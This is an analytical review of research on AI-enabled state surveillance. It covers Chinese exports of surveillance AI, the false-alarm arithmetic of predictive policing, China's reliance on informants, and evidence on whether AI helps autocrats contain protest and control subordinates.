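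His advice had become more specific by then. He wanted governments to publish regular assessments of the risks of their AI systems, and to study the effect on human rights before using AI for tasks such as watching protests with drones. He also proposed a permanent international body on surveillance, open to governments, companies and civil society groups with good records. This would exclude Egypt and Pakistan, as well as companies such as the spyware maker NSO Group. The restriction would protect the body from the authoritarian capture he had warned about in the essay, but it would leave out many of the governments whose behaviour he most wants to change.

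### Following the sales

The index shows where companies' products have been found, but not how many deals the companies made. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) built a database of deals for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, starting with the index's bibliography. They used software to collect the text of its 1,300 sources, and research assistants confirmed that 313 of the sources described an international AI deal. The researchers then searched for other sales by the companies in the index and by the 2,878 surveillance companies in a financial database.

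They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, and the United States was second with 215. So China made only about 15 percent of the deals, even though Chinese companies were in most of the countries in Feldstein's index. China had a larger lead in the number of customers, selling to 83 of the 100 largest economies while the United States sold to 57.

Beraja and colleagues compared these deals with trade in other advanced technologies to find out whether China was unusually strong in surveillance or just exported a lot of everything. For each pair of countries, they recorded whether one sold the technology to the other, and adjusted for distance and the size of both economies. A sale of surveillance AI was about 36 percentage points less likely than a sale of another advanced technology for most exporters, but about 12 points more likely for China.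 The difference, 47 points, is their estimate of China's special advantage.

The comparison is rough because trade statistics have no category for AI. The researchers had to compare deals they found in news reports and company announcements with official trade data. Some of the official categories used to represent advanced technology, such as steam turbines, are also odd choices.

Beraja and colleagues found that China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, after adjusting for its export pattern in other technologies. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 42 points. They found no such bias in American exports.

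This is compatible with Feldstein's finding that democracies are major users. Mature democracies are richer and bought more surveillance AI overall, averaging 18.2 deals per country against 8.5 for the other countries. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more of it relative to their purchases of other advanced technology. They also bought slightly more from China in absolute terms, averaging 2.2 deals per country against 1.6 for mature democracies.

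The timing of the sales gives some support to Feldstein's view that rulers want AI to help them deal with popular opposition. In autocracies and weak democracies, the chance of a Chinese AI deal was 7 to 10 percentage points higher in years with a large rise in unrest (one standard deviation). The researchers found no similar pattern in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States. However, their measure of unrest, which comes from a database of news reports, is very broad and includes demands, investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

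Beraja and colleagues also found that elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese AI during periods of high unrest. They think it more likely that governments bought surveillance and weakened elections as parts of the same effort to tighten control than that the technology caused the decline. Purchases from American companies were associated with a similar decline, although that result is less certain.

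None of this establishes that China exports the technology as a political strategy. The researchers couldn't test whether the Chinese government subsidises sales to autocracies, and they found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese AI. Another possible explanation is that Chinese companies are good at making these products because Chinese police buy so many of them and give the companies training data. Feldstein told Gould that the trade happens both because China promotes and subsidises the tools and because other autocrats already want them.

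More recent accounts suggest that China has kept its lead. Schneier's *Chinese Surveillance and AI* quotes a summary of a report on China's use of AI between 2023 and 2025 that calls China the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance. In 2026, the cybersecurity site HEAL Security described safe city projects in Africa, Central Asia and Eastern Europe, many of which use Chinese hardware. It also reported that in March 2025 Turkish authorities used facial recognition to identify and detain demonstrators the morning after rallies. Turkey has been in Feldstein's index since 2019.

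## Does AI surveillance save rulers money and keep them in power?

Later researchers often cite Feldstein's index or his 2021 book rather than the essay. In *Digital Repression*, a collection they edited for the journal Global Policy, Ogden and Hagen (2023) take their definition of digital repression from the book. In the same collection, Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor cite the index when discussing military spending and the book when discussing civil liberties. IPVM's critique also concerned the index. None of them addresses the essay's argument that AI makes repression cheaper and protects rulers from their own forces.

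Other researchers have studied the same claims without presenting their work as a reply to Feldstein. Beraja, Kao and colleagues noted in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that there was still almost no systematic evidence on whether AI helps governments keep political control.

### The cost of false alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI can make repression cheaper, faster and more precise, at least in the short run. They dispute the more ambitious claim that software can pick out future opponents from a whole population. Their article appeared in the Journal of Democracy seven years after Feldstein's and doesn't cite him.

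Any such system needs a threshold, the level of suspicion at which it flags someone. Lowering the threshold lets the police catch more real opponents, but they also catch more harmless people, whose treatment may cause a backlash.

Opponents are also rare, so even accurate software can flag far more harmless people than threats. Suppose software scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is 99 percent accurate for both the threats and the harmless people. It will flag about ten threats and about 10,000 harmless people, which is 1 percent of the other 999,990. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flags will be a threat.

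The cost depends on what the police do with the list. If they detain everyone on it, they will be holding 10,000 harmless people. If they spend an hour checking each name, the work would occupy about five officers for a year. The software would still save labour, since checking a million people would take far longer. But an hour may not be enough to discover whether someone is secretly planning a protest, and officers who find nothing in hundreds of cases may stop looking carefully.

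Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, but more accurate software would. At 99.99 percent accuracy, the same scan would flag only about 100 harmless people. They argue more convincingly that governments are unlikely to get such accuracy. People who know what the software looks for will use coded language or leave their phones at home. Local officials may hide trouble or exaggerate threats to please their superiors, and the companies selling the software may overstate how well it works.

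False alarms are less of a problem when the police already know whom they want. Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI is good at identifying known people in controlled settings, but much less reliable at finding "risky" people among millions whom the police have no prior reason to suspect. Feldstein's imaginary one-party government uses AI for both tasks, and its search for likely dissenters produces many false alarms. Face matching can also produce many if cameras scan enough people, but an officer can often check a match by asking for identification, which can't show whether someone will become a dissident.

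Their main example of backlash is less convincing as a test of prediction. During the Covid-19 pandemic, China's Health Code gave people a green, yellow or red status that determined where they could go, and it sent some into quarantine without a clear explanation. In 2022, officials in Henan Province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Such abuses added to public anger before the nationwide protests that November. But the Henan officials apparently knew exactly whom they were targeting, so this was not a prediction error. The November protesters were also angry about the lockdowns, which would have been unpopular even if the codes had been perfectly accurate.

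### China still relies on informants

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, studied the labour behind Chinese surveillance by piecing together figures from local yearbooks. This research led to his 2024 book, *The Sentinel State*, whose publisher describes the system as "above all a labor-intensive project".

Pei agrees with part of Feldstein's reasoning. In an interview with Kuo (2024) for The Diplomat, he said that preventing resistance costs less than crushing it, and that soldiers may refuse a dictator's orders in a crisis. But he credits China's success at prevention mostly to the Communist Party's organisation. The party spreads surveillance among police, universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees, and special party committees coordinate the work at every level of government.

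Pei told the China Leadership Monitor that ordinary informants probably make up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of China's population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. That estimate excludes the more specialised informants the police recruit. The share is close to the 1 percent that Feldstein gives for East Germany, so decades of better technology don't seem to have made informants unnecessary.

China has far fewer full-time secret police for its size than East Germany had. Pei told Kuo that the main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000 agents, while a force on the scale of the Stasi would have 8.4 million. Pei attributes the difference mainly to the number of other organisations that share the work, though it looks like the saving Feldstein predicted. Companies and universities pay for some of the work, and most informants are unpaid. This moves much of the cost out of the party's security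 budget and makes the system look cheaper than it is.

Some surveillance work is hard to automate. Officials and informants still have to check in person where people on the watch lists are. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch a single target. The equipment also needs maintenance workers, because facial recognition cameras work badly when dirty and data networks break down. Local governments cover about 85 percent of domestic security spending, and Pei doubts they can all afford the upkeep if the economy stays weak.

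Pei's estimates also suggest that the system can expand only so far. He estimates that the two main watch lists contain 7.3 to 12.7 million people, slightly under 1 percent of the population. He thinks surveillance works fairly well at that size but could become overwhelmed if another 1 percent turned to protest or other hostile activity. Feldstein expected AI to free rulers from the limits of human attention, but in Pei's account those limits still apply when the government watches the people it worries about most.

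Governments that buy Chinese equipment may get less from it than China does. Pei expects them to become better at surveillance, but they can't import the Communist Party or its network of volunteers. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor are closer to Feldstein. In their chapter for Ogden and Hagen, they argue that a government no longer needs to recruit and arm thousands of loyal people to watch the public, because it can buy the technology and train a small staff. In a passage that Kling quotes in *1984 finally has arrived*, they and Joseph Wright similarly write that "no one has to pay a software program to monitor people's text messages". Reading a message by machine is surely cheaper than having an officer read it, though someone still has to pay for the computers, the software and the people who act on the results.

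The best evidence that AI replaces police comes from *AI-tocracy*, in which Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired significantly fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition. A larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs rather than patrols. This fits Feldstein's claim that software does some of the work of security forces. However, the study covers hiring rather than the total number of police, and it doesn't show whether the savings on wages exceeded the cost of the technology.

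Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) compares Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance at different times. It finds that surveillance led local governments to spend more on public security and arrest more political activists, but provide fewer public goods. Xu argues that a ruler who can't tell who opposes him has to keep everyone reasonably content, for example with public services. Once he can identify his opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. AI could therefore save a ruler money on keeping people content even while the police budget grows, a possibility that Feldstein largely overlooks.

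### Trusting the engineers instead

In *The AI Autocrat* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier agree with Feldstein that AI could reduce the problem of disloyal subordinates. They apply the point to the whole government, including censors, propagandists and bureaucrats.

Summarizing the article in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) explains that dictators have usually had to choose between loyalty and competence. A talented general can win wars but also lead a coup, so the safer choice is often a mediocre general. A ruler can use AI to get around this problem, either by watching his subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

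China tried the first approach with Zero Trust, a system that looked for corruption by comparing records from more than 150 government databases. Chen reported in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* that it had helped catch 8,721 officials, even though the government had limited it to 30 counties and cities. Gunitsky writes that local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

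The system seems to have been good at finding disloyal or dishonest agents, which supports Feldstein's argument. But the ruler still needed those agents to run the country, and together they were powerful enough to get rid of the system. Soldiers would presumably be at least as able to resist. Feldstein's argument assumes that a ruler who has better information about his subordinates can act on it, but here the government apparently couldn't, or decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

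Governments have gone less far in replacing people with AI. Margarita Simonyan, who heads the Russian network RT, has said that some of its presenters are AI-generated and need no salary. AI presenters also can't interrupt the news with an anti-war sign, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are mostly ambitions. A television presenter is also much easier to replace than a riot policeman, whose job is to use force.

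Gunitsky and Schneier mainly object that someone has to build, maintain and retrain the software. The ruler can't judge this work himself, so he depends on a few engineers. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes betrayed them. The engineers can decide which threats the system flags and what information reaches the ruler. During an attempted coup, they could secretly side with the challenger and delay the warnings by a few hours.

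This is a serious problem for Feldstein, because relying on fewer people doesn't help a ruler much if those people are more powerful and harder to check. But a small group is easier to pay well and to watch. Engineers don't command troops, so they would need allies to seize power. A ruler might also have two teams check each other's work, much as dictators have often set up rival security services.

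The evidence for the danger is still indirect. Gunitsky notes that when IT specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, the government gave tech workers deferments from conscription and subsidised their mortgages. These measures show how much the government needed them, but not that any of them threatened President Vladimir Putin. A country at war has many other reasons to keep its programmers.

Many autocrats will also have to rent advanced AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate the giant data centre that the Emirates is building in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026, after an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, the company shut them off for everyone until the end of the month. Feldstein warned that governments using Chinese surveillance equipment would come under pressure from China. A ruler who buys from an American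 company may depend less on local officers but give Washington similar leverage over him.

### Does it prevent protests?

Beraja and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether AI reduces unrest. They took 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news articles, and searched 2,997,105 government contracts for facial recognition purchases. Police bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest.

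AI's effect on unrest is hard to measure because places with a lot of unrest buy more AI. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if AI causes protests. The researchers got around this by using the weather. When there was unrest elsewhere in China, local weather, such as the presence or absence of thunder, affected whether unrest also broke out in a particular prefecture (a district below a province). They could then test if weather that usually encouraged unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI.

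A large increase in police AI (one standard deviation) reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't have this effect, so the reduction probably wasn't just a sign of a modern or well-run local government.

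This is good evidence for Feldstein's view that AI helps contain popular opposition, but it has limits. Although the weather varied by chance, AI purchases did not, so the police forces that bought AI may have differed from the others in other ways. The estimate for AI alone is also fairly uncertain and is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level in only two of the four versions. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, though the researchers found similar results for each type.

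Fewer local disturbances don't necessarily make a regime safer. Beraja and colleagues say they are not claiming that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Pei attributes much of that stability to economic growth, and he thinks only people inside the regime pose a plausible threat to Xi Jinping's rule. If he is right, facial recognition on the streets protects Xi from the public, who are less of a threat to him than insiders are.

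Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright studied autocracies in general. In the chapter for Ogden and Hagen, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor report that autocrats who use more digital repression face a lower risk of protest, including large, sustained protests like Egypt's in 2011. However, CNAS's *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), the introduction to the original study, defines digital repression broadly enough to include internet censorship and bots as well as AI. We therefore can't infer from this result how much AI contributes.

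They also found that dictatorships using more digital repression tended to use more torture and kill more opponents. Feldstein expected AI to reduce the need for physical force, but this result and Xu's finding that arrests rose in China suggest otherwise. Better information may make violence more attractive to a ruler because he can direct it at the people who threaten him and avoid angering everyone else.

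Iran is the recent case that is hardest to reconcile with the idea that surveillance can replace force. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI-driven cameras to identify women who broke the compulsory dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that women continued to defy the rules and that millions of people joined an uprising in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The uprising was the largest since 1979. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and more than 30,000 people may have died.

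The cameras may have helped prevent other uprisings, so one uprising doesn't show that they had no effect. They were also there to enforce a dress code, which is a different task from finding the organisers of a revolt. But when prevention failed, the government still needed armed men who were willing to shoot, and it used foreign fighters, a much older way than AI of dealing with the problem of loyalty.

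### Feldstein's later views

In his later book *The Rise of Digital Repression* (2021), Feldstein found that governments that restrict civil liberties more also use more digital repression. The officials he interviewed said low prices were the most compelling reason to buy Chinese technology.

By 2023, Feldstein had become more sceptical of explanations that begin with the technology. In his chapter for Ogden and Hagen, he criticises experts who treat digital technology as an outside shock and pay too little attention to why governments want it. He also writes that there is "scant evidence" that China exports repressive technology as part of a grand strategy to spread its model of government. This is a change from the essay, which treats China's strategic aims as a major reason for the spread of AI surveillance.

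In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) again focus on technology. They list scale, speed and efficiency as AI's advantages for authoritarian leaders, but not loyalty, which was central to the 2019 article. They describe AI as helping security agents search messages, bank records and drone footage rather than replacing the agents. They also argue that as advanced models become cheaper to run, governments with fewer resources can afford tools that only a few repressive states used in 2021.

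They stress that the public benefits too. Their examples are the defeat of a powerful incumbent in Hungary, where new channels of communication helped expose corruption, and the young protesters who forced out the leaders of Nepal and Bangladesh. But these people relied largely on smartphones and social media, so the examples are weak evidence about AI. A better example, from an online article in the Journal of Democracy, is fact-checking groups that use AI to analyse claims. The article also counts encrypted messaging, which doesn't need AI.

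Feldstein and Joshi report that the average country's digital repression score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. The number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91. They call AI "a big factor" in the increase.

The scores can't establish this. They cover internet shutdowns and censorship as well as surveillance, and a government can shut down the internet without AI. The count of countries above the average is even less useful, because the average moved. Feldstein and Joshi also mention elected leaders who turned against democratic norms after taking office. These leaders could have raised the scores even if the technology had not changed. To separate their effect from that of AI, researchers would need to record when each government began using AI, then check whether its score rose faster afterwards than the scores of similar governments that had not yet adopted it.
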